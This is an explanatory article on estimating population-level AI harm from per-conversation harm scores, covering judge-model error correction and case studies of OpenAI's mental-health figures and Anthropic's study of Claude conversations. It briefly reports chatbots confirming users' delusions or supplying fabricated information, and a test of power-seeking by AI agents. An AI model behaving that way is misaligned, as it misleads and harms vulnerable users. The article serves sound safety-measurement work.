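# Aggregating per-interaction AI harm scores into organizational and societal risk estimates

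## Harm scores and the claims built on them

Companies that run AI chatbots, and researchers who evaluate them, grade single interactions for harm. A *harm score* is a label or number for how harmful one message, response or conversation is or could be. Most readers of safety reports care less about any one conversation than about how many people a product affects, what a company that uses it could lose, or whether society is worse off. A *roll-up* is any inference from harm scores to a claim about a group, an organization or a population.

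Aggregate estimates already appear in the press. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder, a technology news site, multiplied that by roughly 800 million weekly users and reported that about 560,000 people a week could show psychotic symptoms. The multiplication is correct, but the meaning of the result depends on what OpenAI was scoring.

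### Who assigns the scores, and in what form

Some harm scores come from human reviewers. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses involving serious mental health situations. The experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so software does most of the scoring. Some of this software is classifiers, which sort text into fixed categories. Microsoft's AI services include one that grades text separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each as safe, low, medium or high. Evaluators also use language models as judges. As *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) describes it, the evaluator puts the prompt and the response into a template, and the judge model returns a label or a score. In many studies, the judge is asked only for a yes or no.

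*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human rater's. This measure counts a moderate case graded severe as agreement, so it gives limited assurance about the severe grades, on which the study's best-known figures are based.

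Dividing the number of yeses by the total turns yes-or-no scores into a rate. Ordered grades need a cut-off first. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had a model grade counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, treated 2 and above as harmful, and compared the result with two experts' verdicts. Raw agreement ran from 78% to 87%, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Moving the cut-off to 3 could have lowered the number of dialogues counted as harmful, but not raised it, even though the dialogues were the same. Averaging the grades avoids the cut-off but assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

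Scores on a continuous scale look more exact, but they are easy to misread. According to the Qatar Computing Research Institute's documentation page *Perspective API*, the moderation tool of that name returns the probability that a reader would see a comment as, for example, an insult or a threat. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a "harm score" from 0 to 1, but that score measures how fully an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, completed the task it was given. A score of 0.9 therefore means likely offence in the first case and a nearly finished task in the second, and neither measures the amount of harm. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI advice on human rights, higher scores on the harm scale mean safer advice, with 5 the safest.

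### Distress, poor responses and harm

A harm score may record that the user is in distress, that the model responded badly, or that somebody came to harm afterwards. These often occur together, so it is easy to treat a score for one as a measure of the others.

Suppose an insurance company runs a customer-service chatbot. A frantic woman whose kitchen has flooded asks it whether her policy pays for a hotel, and it wrongly answers no. In the morning her broker corrects the mistake, and the insurer pays. A scorer could find both distress and a serious error in the transcript, yet she has lost nothing. Now suppose a calm landlord asks the same question, believes the same answer and pays €900 for rooms that his policy covered. His loss doesn't appear in the transcript because it happens after the conversation ends.

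Harm in this last sense needs a comparison. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the harm that an act does to a person as

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is the value to that person of what happened, u′ the value of what would have happened under a different act, and d a default, the level that the person could reasonably expect. The act must also have caused the outcome. For the landlord, in euros, u is −900 and both u′ and d are 0, so the harm is 900. For the woman all three are 0. Had the chatbot's reply been correct and had she misread it and paid anyway, she would be €900 worse off, but the reply would not have caused the loss.

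Transcripts rarely show outcomes, so most large studies measure *harm potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to harm, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They also looked for signs that beliefs had become distorted, such as a user acting on a false idea, and found them in 0.048%. They looked for these signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing the second figure by the first does not give the chance that potential turns into harm. They think 0.048% is probably a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to the conversation to say so.

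Official definitions also differ on whether potential harm counts as an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count all events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents. Two agencies that publish incident totals could therefore be counting different things.

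*Severity* is the size of the harm if a harmful event occurs. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a single score can make the two hard to distinguish. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses separate scores from 1 to 7, one for how likely the particular user is to suffer harm and one for how bad the harm would be. Microsoft's "severity levels" grade content instead, so a violent passage in a novel can rate high even if it harms no one.

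### Units, prevalence and incidence

The *unit of analysis* is what is being counted: messages, conversations, users, organizations or populations. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. Both figures can be right, because a user who sends one alarming message among fifty counts as one flagged user but adds only one flagged message out of fifty. The unit also affects what a scorer can detect. OpenAI has noted that signals of risk can be spread across messages, so a system that scores each message alone will miss some conversations that someone reading the whole exchange would flag.

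*Prevalence* is the share of units that have a property during a stated period, and *incidence* is the rate at which new cases appear over such a period. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter, illustrates both with influenza. If 400 of 5,000 students in dormitories have it at some point in a winter term, the prevalence is 8%. If one student in a class of 25 arrives already ill and two more fall ill that week, the incidence is 2 in 24, or 8.3 per 100 per week, because the student who was already ill could not become a new case and is left out of the denominator. OpenAI's 0.07% is a weekly prevalence. Someone whose manic episode shows in conversations for three weeks is counted in all three weekly figures but is only one new case.

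*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) provides a template to fill in before counting: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The insurer might measure the prevalence of wrong refusals in chatbot replies from ordinary customer traffic.

### What a roll-up can claim

The insurer's managers could try to make several different claims from one set of scored conversations. One is an expected count, such as the number of wrong refusals in an average month. The share of people affected is a claim about customers, so it requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person. The chance of at least one disaster, such as a family staying in a dangerous house because it believes its policy won't cover a hotel, depends on the worst cases, and an average gives almost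 no information about those. To state the size of a loss, the managers need severities as well as counts. A claim about a causal effect on society, such as that insurance chatbots leave more households out of pocket after floods, requires a comparison with a world in which the insurers had kept their telephone lines.

The expected count is the simplest of these:

expected count = number of interactions × rate.

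To give a sense of scale, Sharma and colleagues applied a rate of 0.076% to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which implies about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Conversations are plainly not independent of one another. The same person returns, and the same model answers everyone. The formula holds regardless. Let Xᵢ be 1 if interaction i has the harmful property and 0 if it does not, and let pᵢ be the probability that it does. The expected value of Xᵢ is then pᵢ. Take two interactions and write P(a, b) for the probability that X₁ = a and X₂ = b. Summing over all values of a and b,

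E[X₁ + X₂] = Σ (a + b) P(a, b) = Σ a P(a, b) + Σ b P(a, b).

In the sum that contains a, adding P(a, b) over both values of b gives the probability that X₁ = a, however the two interactions are related. That sum therefore equals p₁, and the other equals p₂ by the same reasoning. Extending this one interaction at a time gives a total of p₁ + … + p_N for N interactions, which is N times the average rate. The proof doesn't require independence because it never multiplies the probabilities of separate interactions together.

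Suppose two conversations each have a 10% chance of a wrong reply. If they are independent, exactly one goes wrong with probability 0.18 and both with probability 0.01, so the expected number of wrong replies is 0.18 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.2. If they always go wrong together, the expected number is still 2 × 0.10 = 0.2. Correlated failures need a separate analysis because correlation changes how much the actual number tends to differ from the expected one.

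The formula needs a correct rate because a scorer's mistakes carry over into the count. OpenAI warns that with properties this rare, even small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

The rate and the number of interactions must also come from the same population. Sharma and colleagues measured one week of Claude conversations in December 2025 and applied the result to a hypothetical chatbot. In their data, moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If ten percentage points of traffic shifted from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least about 0.7 percentage points (0.10 × (8% − 1%)), even with the same model. Rates from test sets are even less suitable. OpenAI's updated GPT-5 fell short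 on 8% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, but the company had picked them because they were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that such error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that rates from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, will vastly overstate how common those outputs are in typical use.

Finally, anyone who reads the count as a total of harm assumes that harms can be added. The plainest problem is that the groups being counted can overlap. OpenAI's weekly figures are 0.07% of users for psychosis or mania, 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent and 0.15% for emotional reliance, and some users fall into more than one group. With 800 million users, the three counts sum to 2.96 million, but the number of distinct people could be as low as 1.2 million. Beckers and colleagues raise a deeper problem.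 If person i suffers one unit of harm with probability pᵢ, the expected total is p₁ + … + pₙ, which is the same whether 1,000 victims in a population of 100,000 are scattered at random or all belong to one poor minority. Enough moderate headaches will also outweigh a death. Many people would refuse to choose a policy by such sums, even though the arithmetic is correct.

### The chain from score to society

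*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives an example similar to the invented insurer. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the customers are the users. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer-service chatbots in *Risk levels* among applications that present no particular risk. Most single conversations with one would fit that description. The following example uses invented figures to show how the insurer might get from such conversations to a claim about society.

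| Step | What the insurer concludes | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A judge model marks a reply as a wrong refusal of cover | A definition of "wrong refusal" that the judge applies as intended |
| Rate | 20 of 5,000 sampled conversations carry the mark: 0.4% | A random sample, and a correction for the judge's errors |
| Expected count | 200,000 conversations a month × 0.4% = 800 | A coming month that resembles the sampled one |
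| People | The 800 conversations come from 600 customers | Records that link conversations to customers |
| Harm | 60 customers believe the reply and lose €700 each: €42,000 | Follow-up on what customers did, and the severity of each loss |
| Organization | €42,000 in an ordinary month, and far more if a faulty update spoils most replies at once | A composition model (a stated rule for forming a group-level figure from lower-level ones), and the odds of failures together |
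| Society | Chatbots like this one leave more households out of pocket | Data on other insurers, and on what would have happened without chatbots |

From the fourth step on, most of the missing facts are not in the transcripts. The last step can even change the result from an increase in harm to a decrease. If the insurer's telephone staff used to refuse cover wrongly in 0.6% of calls, the same 200,000 enquiries would have produced 1,200 wrong refusals, and the chatbot's 800 would be an improvement.

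Published measures cluster near the start of the chain that leads from an AI system to harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. It traces the chain from an attribute of a system, through a measure of that attribute, to a hazard (an attribute outside its safe range) and then to harm in people's lives. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% assessed its output, with some overlap, while 25% assessed the interaction between users and output. Many had no clear connection to where people experience harm.

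Hoffmann started with reports of harm in the AI Incident Database and traced the "chain of harm" back to the system's behaviour. These reports include outcomes, which transcripts lack. But they have no usable denominator, because the database depends on what journalists choose to cover, and its mix of cases may not match how often each kind occurs.

Both methods miss some harms. Hoffmann's examples include the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships, which are seldom discrete events. A student who no longer writes without AI help may have had two hundred conversations with a chatbot, and a judge could correctly mark each one harmless.

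## From flagged conversations to a rate of harm

In the insurer's example, a judge model marked 20 of 5,000 sampled conversations as wrong refusals, or 0.4%. The true share could be higher or lower, because the judge misses some wrong refusals and marks some good replies by mistake. These errors shift the figure only a little when wrong refusals are common, but when wrong refusals are rare, good replies marked by mistake can make up most of it.

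### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations that a classifier flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. A conversation counts as harmful if a careful human reviewer would judge that it has whatever property the classifier is meant to detect.

Take a million conversations, of which 0.07% are harmful, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

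| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are so many harmless conversations that 999 of its 1,629 flags, or 61%, are false. The flagged share is 0.163%, more than twice the true rate. On a test set in which 10% of conversations were harmful, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. High precision on a test set with many harmful cases is therefore not evidence of high precision in ordinary traffic.

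### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let π be the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and p the flagged share. Flags come from harmful conversations that the classifier catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

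This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. It works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, meaning the classifier does better than chance. In the example, it gives 0.000629 / 0.899, or 0.07%, which is the rate we started from.

Now suppose that the specificity is 99.95% instead of 99.9%. The same 1,629 flags then imply a prevalence of 0.001129 / 0.8995, or about 0.126%. Raising the specificity by 0.05 percentage points thus raises the estimate by 80%. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, with specificity still at 99.9%, the estimate would rise only from 0.07% to 0.079%.

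*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected flagged share is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. For the classifier in the example, this threshold is 0.99%, so its flagged share overstates the rate of any harm that occurs in fewer than about one conversation in a hundred.

The correction can also fail when the flagged share is close to or below the judge's false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model with an estimated specificity of 96.8% to judge whether different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. False positives alone would produce a flagged share of 3.2%, so the formula gives a negative rate for any lower share, which the study replaces with zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*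 (2026), the specificity for one set of film data was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking by AI agents, applies the correction to a judge that flagged 51 runs across 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%. A specificity of 98.2% would produce about that many flags even if no agent had sought power, so the result depends on how precisely the specificity can be estimated from the human labels.

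Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in agents that handle transactions. In one setting it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a rate from zero flags. As a rough illustration, the paper calculates that if such a judge flagged one case in ten, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%.

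### The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, published their study in January 2026. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out purely technical work, simple factual questions and deliberate misuse. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample, for Claude Opus 4.5 to grade.

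Opus graded three kinds of "disempowerment potential". The potential for reality distortion is mild if the chatbot lets a minor error pass, moderate if it endorses a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Value judgment distortion becomes severe when the user systematically hands moral judgments to the chatbot, and action distortion when the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Opus also graded "amplifying factors", such as a user's vulnerability, which may make harm more likely without being harm themselves. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

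| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

The rate of 1 in 1,300 is the familiar 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations in the sample.

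The study calls a distortion "actualized" if the conversation shows signs that it actually occurred. Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). Users had, for example, adopted a conspiracy theory and ended relationships because of it. Actualized action distortion appeared in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), typically when a user sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. Opus found no actualized value judgment distortion. The confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is very large, and they account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the classifier.

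### What the validation supports

To check Opus's grades, one person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, producing 350 labels. Opus gave the same grade for 74.29% of the labels and was within one level for 96.29%.

The looseness of the second measure matters most for the severe rate, because moderate cases are more common and some could be graded as severe. Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If Opus graded just 10% of truly moderate conversations as severe, this would add about 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, more than half of the reported 0.076%, yet agreement within one level would still be 100%. Grading 10% of truly severe conversations as moderate would offset less than 0.01 points of that increase.

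The screening step reduces false severe grades by removing most of the harmless conversations before Opus grades the rest. The 1,140 severe grades are 1.03% of the 110,233 conversations Opus graded. If it wrongly gave a severe grade to 0.5% of those conversations, nearly half of the severe cases would be false and the true rate would be about 0.04%. An error rate a little over 1% could account for all of them. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out, because even if the human grader had found no false severe grades among 50 non-severe conversations, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take roughly 300 such conversations, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

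The study contains an example of false flags. One scale, authority projection, was meant to find users who treat Claude as a master or guide. Among 539 conversations that Opus flagged on this scale, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with the user as master and Claude as servant. This shows that the grader can make the same mistake repeatedly, though it does not mean that its reality distortion grades are equally unreliable.

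Sharma and colleagues tested the screening model on 5,000 other conversations, which they also ran through the full grading. The screening model discarded 12.07% of the conversations that Opus graded moderate or severe on any scale, so they report that it keeps almost 90% of relevant cases. For the three kinds of distortion potential, it discarded 11.70%. If it discarded severe reality distortion at that rate too, correcting for the loss would raise the estimated rate from 0.076% to 0.086%. The test can't reveal cases that both models miss, because the comparison grades came from Opus and not from a person.

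Privacy explains some of these gaps. No person read the raw transcripts in the main sample. The test conversations came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The 50 that the human graded were all in English, and the researchers deliberately included extra cases that looked severe. Error rates measured on such a set may not hold for a random week of traffic. The researchers acknowledge this limit and warn that their results "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates".

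The checks on actualized harm were even weaker. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the model's answers matched their own on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many of them when they searched a larger dataset. This is a fair argument that the false-positive rate is low in absolute terms, but the estimated rate of harm is only 0.048%, and a false-positive rate of 0.03% would account for most of it.

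The researchers call the actualized rates a likely lower bound because users may never report back, which amounts to saying that the classifier's sensitivity is low. The classifier also misses users who never realize that the advice was bad. The rates are lower bounds if missed cases outnumber false flags. Suppose the classifier catches one real case in five. If its false-positive rate is 0.01%, the reported 0.048% implies a true rate of 0.19%, about four times as high. If its false-positive rate is 0.04%, the implied true rate is 0.04%, so the reported figure is not a lower bound. The first case seems more plausible because so much of a person's life never appears in a chat, but the published checks are not enough to determine which case is correct.

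### The rise in feedback data

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in conversations that users had rated. They applied the same grading to 563,612 of these, from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share with signs of actualized reality distortion reached about 1% in August, then partly declined. The August rate was about 20 times the rate in the December sample of ordinary traffic, so levels in the two datasets are not comparable.

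A trend is in one way easier to measure than a level. If a classifier's error rates stay the same, the constant term 1 − Sp drops out when one flagged share is subtracted from another:

p₂ − p₁ = (Se + Sp − 1)(π₂ − π₁).

A steady rate of false flags therefore cannot create a rise, but a change in who rates conversations can. Rating is voluntary, and users may do it mainly when the chatbot has been unusually good or bad. As models improved, fewer users may have complained about broken code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

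High-risk topics became more common in the feedback, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. The data are good evidence that rated conversations changed, but weaker evidence that Claude's effect on its users changed.

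A judge's error rates can also change with the model under study. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges distinguished right from wrong answers by two models, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting the results for both models with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

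### Correcting a rate with human labels

In practice, nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly. Recent methods estimate them, or avoid needing them, by having people label a small sample that the judge has also graded.

Lee and colleagues put estimated error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in them. Let n be the number of conversations that only the judge grades, m₀ the number of harmless conversations that people label, and m₁ the number of harmful ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

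[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

For a rare harm, π² is tiny, so the sensitivity term hardly matters. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, and reducing it requires many human-labelled harmless conversations. Even with 10,000 of them, the 95% interval in the worked example would run from almost zero to 0.14%, however many conversations the judge graded.

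Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead measures how much the judge overcounts in the human-labelled sample and subtracts that from the estimate. Suppose people label 5,000 random conversations and find 3 harmful, while the judge flags 8. The overcount is 5 in 5,000, or 0.10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 0.163% to 0.063%. If people had found 4 harmful conversations instead of 3, the estimate would be 0.083%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's grades a weight that falls towards zero when they add little information.

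*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a rare harm. It gives the number of random human labels each method would need to estimate a true rate of 0.07% to within 0.02 percentage points with 95% confidence, assuming a sensitivity of 90% and unlimited free grades from the judge.

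| Method | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 126,000 | 19,000 |
| PPI | 103,000 | 16,000 |
| Human labels alone | 67,000 | 67,000 |
| PPI++ | 44,000 | 15,000 |

At a specificity of 99.9%, two of the three corrections need more labels than ignoring the judge. Removing nine tenths of the false flags saves far more work than choosing a better formula. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

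Rogan–Gladen has an advantage for rare harms. It needs only the judge's error rates among harmful and harmless conversations separately, so the labelled set can contain a much larger share of harmful cases than ordinary traffic does. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, PPI became biased when the labelled set and the traffic had different true rates, but Rogan–Gladen did not. This requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled set as in the traffic. A labelled set full of borderline emotional conversations could easily violate this condition, because a judge is more likely to misread those than a request to fix a spreadsheet.

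*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for its software, citing evidence that PPI can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few labels. That minimum is too small for rare harms. If a harm has a prevalence of 0.07%, a random sample of 15 would contain no harmful case 99% of the time.

It takes less work to choose more carefully which conversations people read. If reviewers checked 400 of the 1,629 flags in the worked example, they would find about 39% correct, give or take 5 points. Multiplying by the flagged share gives 0.063%, with a range of about 0.055% to 0.071%. This is the rate of harm that the classifier caught, so it is a lower bound on the total. Calculating it requires no estimate of specificity. In the Claude study, if people had read a few hundred of the 1,140 conversations graded severe, with the users' permission,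 the result would have been a much firmer figure than the 50 test conversations gave.

The missed cases are harder to count because they are scattered among the unflagged conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples riskier-looking content more often and weights the results to undo the imbalance. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. This weighting corrects the sampling bias, but a language model assigns the labels, so people still have to check them against their own as models and policies change.

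### When a rough rate is good enough

Many decisions do not need an exact rate. Suppose the company in the worked example knows only that its specificity is between 99.9% and 99.95% and its sensitivity between 50% and 90%. The 1,629 flags then imply a true rate between 0.07% and 0.23%. If the company would hire crisis specialists at any rate above 0.05%, it can hire them now, because more labelling would not change the decision. But if the specificity might be as low as 99.8%, false flags could explain the whole count, and the company should check some flags before hiring.

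Rankings can also be correct despite large errors. In the Claude study, severe vulnerability was about 18 times as common as severe action distortion potential. Unless the grader missed most of the action cases, about 95% of the vulnerability flags would have to be false to reverse that order. Severe reality distortion potential was only 1.6 times as common as severe value judgment distortion potential, so that order could reverse if 40% of the reality distortion flags were false. A team with the budget to work on only one of those two problems would need better data or a reason other than frequency to choose between them.

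A low rate is a poor reason to drop a problem unless someone has measured the judge's sensitivity. The judge in *Catching One in Five* flagged nothing in one setting, so a manager who ranked problems by number of flags would have put the problem in that setting last.

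## From messages and conversations to people affected over time

Even a perfectly corrected rate describes only the messages or conversations that were scored. To estimate how many people were affected, often over a longer period than the one measured, an analyst has to know how the flagged conversations are distributed among users and whether the same users reappear from week to week.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

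In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of distress appeared in ChatGPT and how much an update to its GPT-5 model had improved the replies. The headcounts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure used in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, a news item on the Australian Psychological Society's website.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
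|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| People a week | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' verdicts | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant replies in an automated test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

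A reply is non-compliant if it falls short in any way of the behaviour OpenAI wants. For psychosis and mania, non-compliant replies fell by 89% in the automated test (from 73% to 8%), 65% in live traffic and 39% in the clinicians' reviews. These drops differ so much partly because the live-traffic figures compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. All three measures showed improvement, and there is some support from Transluce, an independent evaluator. In August 2026 it reported that, in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants, newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with roleplay and creative writing about suicide.

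The falls of 65% to 80% are in the rate of non-compliant replies, so they don't mean fewer users are distressed. They can't be used to calculate how many users got poor replies, because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. A 65% fall could take non-compliant replies from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received one relevant reply a week, 42,000 of them would get a poor one each week at a rate of 3.5%, and 4,200 at 0.35%.

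The clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies they approved. If each approved half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful fraction of unsafe conversations. But it did not publish its system's precision or recall (also called sensitivity), so outsiders cannot correct the reported shares for classification errors.

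OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its definitions and tools keep changing. It does not appear to have since revised the shares for its whole user base. The closest thing to an update is a first report on teen use. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered that report's release in October 2026.

But the user base had grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Multiplying that by the old 0.15% gives 1.8 million people a week, but this assumes that today's users resemble those of October 2025. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time, and its users have become more diverse. Someone who talks to it daily has more chances to reveal distress than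 someone who opens it twice a week, so the weekly share could rise even if nobody's mental health got worse.

### Messages, users and years

If both shares use the same definition, dividing one by the other shows how many flagged messages a flagged user sends. Let k be the average number of messages that an active user sends in a week. Then

flagged messages per flagged user = k × (share of messages) / (share of users).

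If the average user sends k messages a week, flagged users send about k/7 flagged messages for psychosis or mania and k/5 for emotional reliance. If k were 35, a figure invented for illustration, that would be about five and seven messages. Because the published percentages are rounded, 0.01% could mean anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the estimate of five could be as low as two or as high as eight.

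Dividing flagged messages by flagged users is misleading for suicide because OpenAI's two figures use different criteria. The user figure covers "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Someone who writes that they wish they could go to sleep and not wake up may therefore be counted in the message figure but not the user figure. Dividing 0.05% of messages by 0.15% of users would suggest about 12 flagged messages per flagged user, but if half of those messages came from people outside the user count, the real figure would be about six.

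A classifier error rate that looks negligible for messages can also matter a great deal when counting users. Suppose a system flags a user whenever it flags any of their messages, and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week then has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, which is not far below the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis or mania. OpenAI has not explained how it turned flags into user counts, so this example may not describe its method.

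Converting weeks to years requires knowing about turnover. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total is 1.2 million. If they are different people each week, it is 52 × 1.2 million, or about 62 million. In general, with a stable user base,

people in a year = 52 × people in a week / average number of weeks in which each person shows signs.

If people are flagged in an average of ten weeks a year, the yearly total is 6.2 million people, and if the average is four weeks, it is 15.6 million. OpenAI could settle which total is closer by counting the distinct accounts flagged over a year, though some people have several accounts.

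That count would need more accurate flags than the weekly one. Suppose half of the 1.2 million weekly flags are correct and always concern the same 600,000 people, while the false flags concern new people each week. Over a year, the false flags would reach 31.2 million people, and only 2% of all the people flagged would be true cases, compared with 50% in any single week. Requiring flags in two or more weeks would remove most of the false cases, but also anyone whose crisis lasted only a few days.

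### How the spread of risk changes the headcount

The study of Claude conversations found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If this rate held for a year in which every user had 100 conversations, the average user would have 0.076 such conversations, regardless of how risk varied between people. But the share of users who had at least one would depend heavily on that variation.

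If every conversation carries the same independent risk, a user who has 100 conversations in a year avoids a severe conversation with probability (1 − 0.00076)¹⁰⁰ = 0.927, so about 7.3% of users have at least one. If instead only 1% of users are at risk, each of their conversations must have a 7.6% chance of being severe to produce the same overall rate. Nearly all of these users will have at least one severe conversation in 100, so about 1% of all users are affected.

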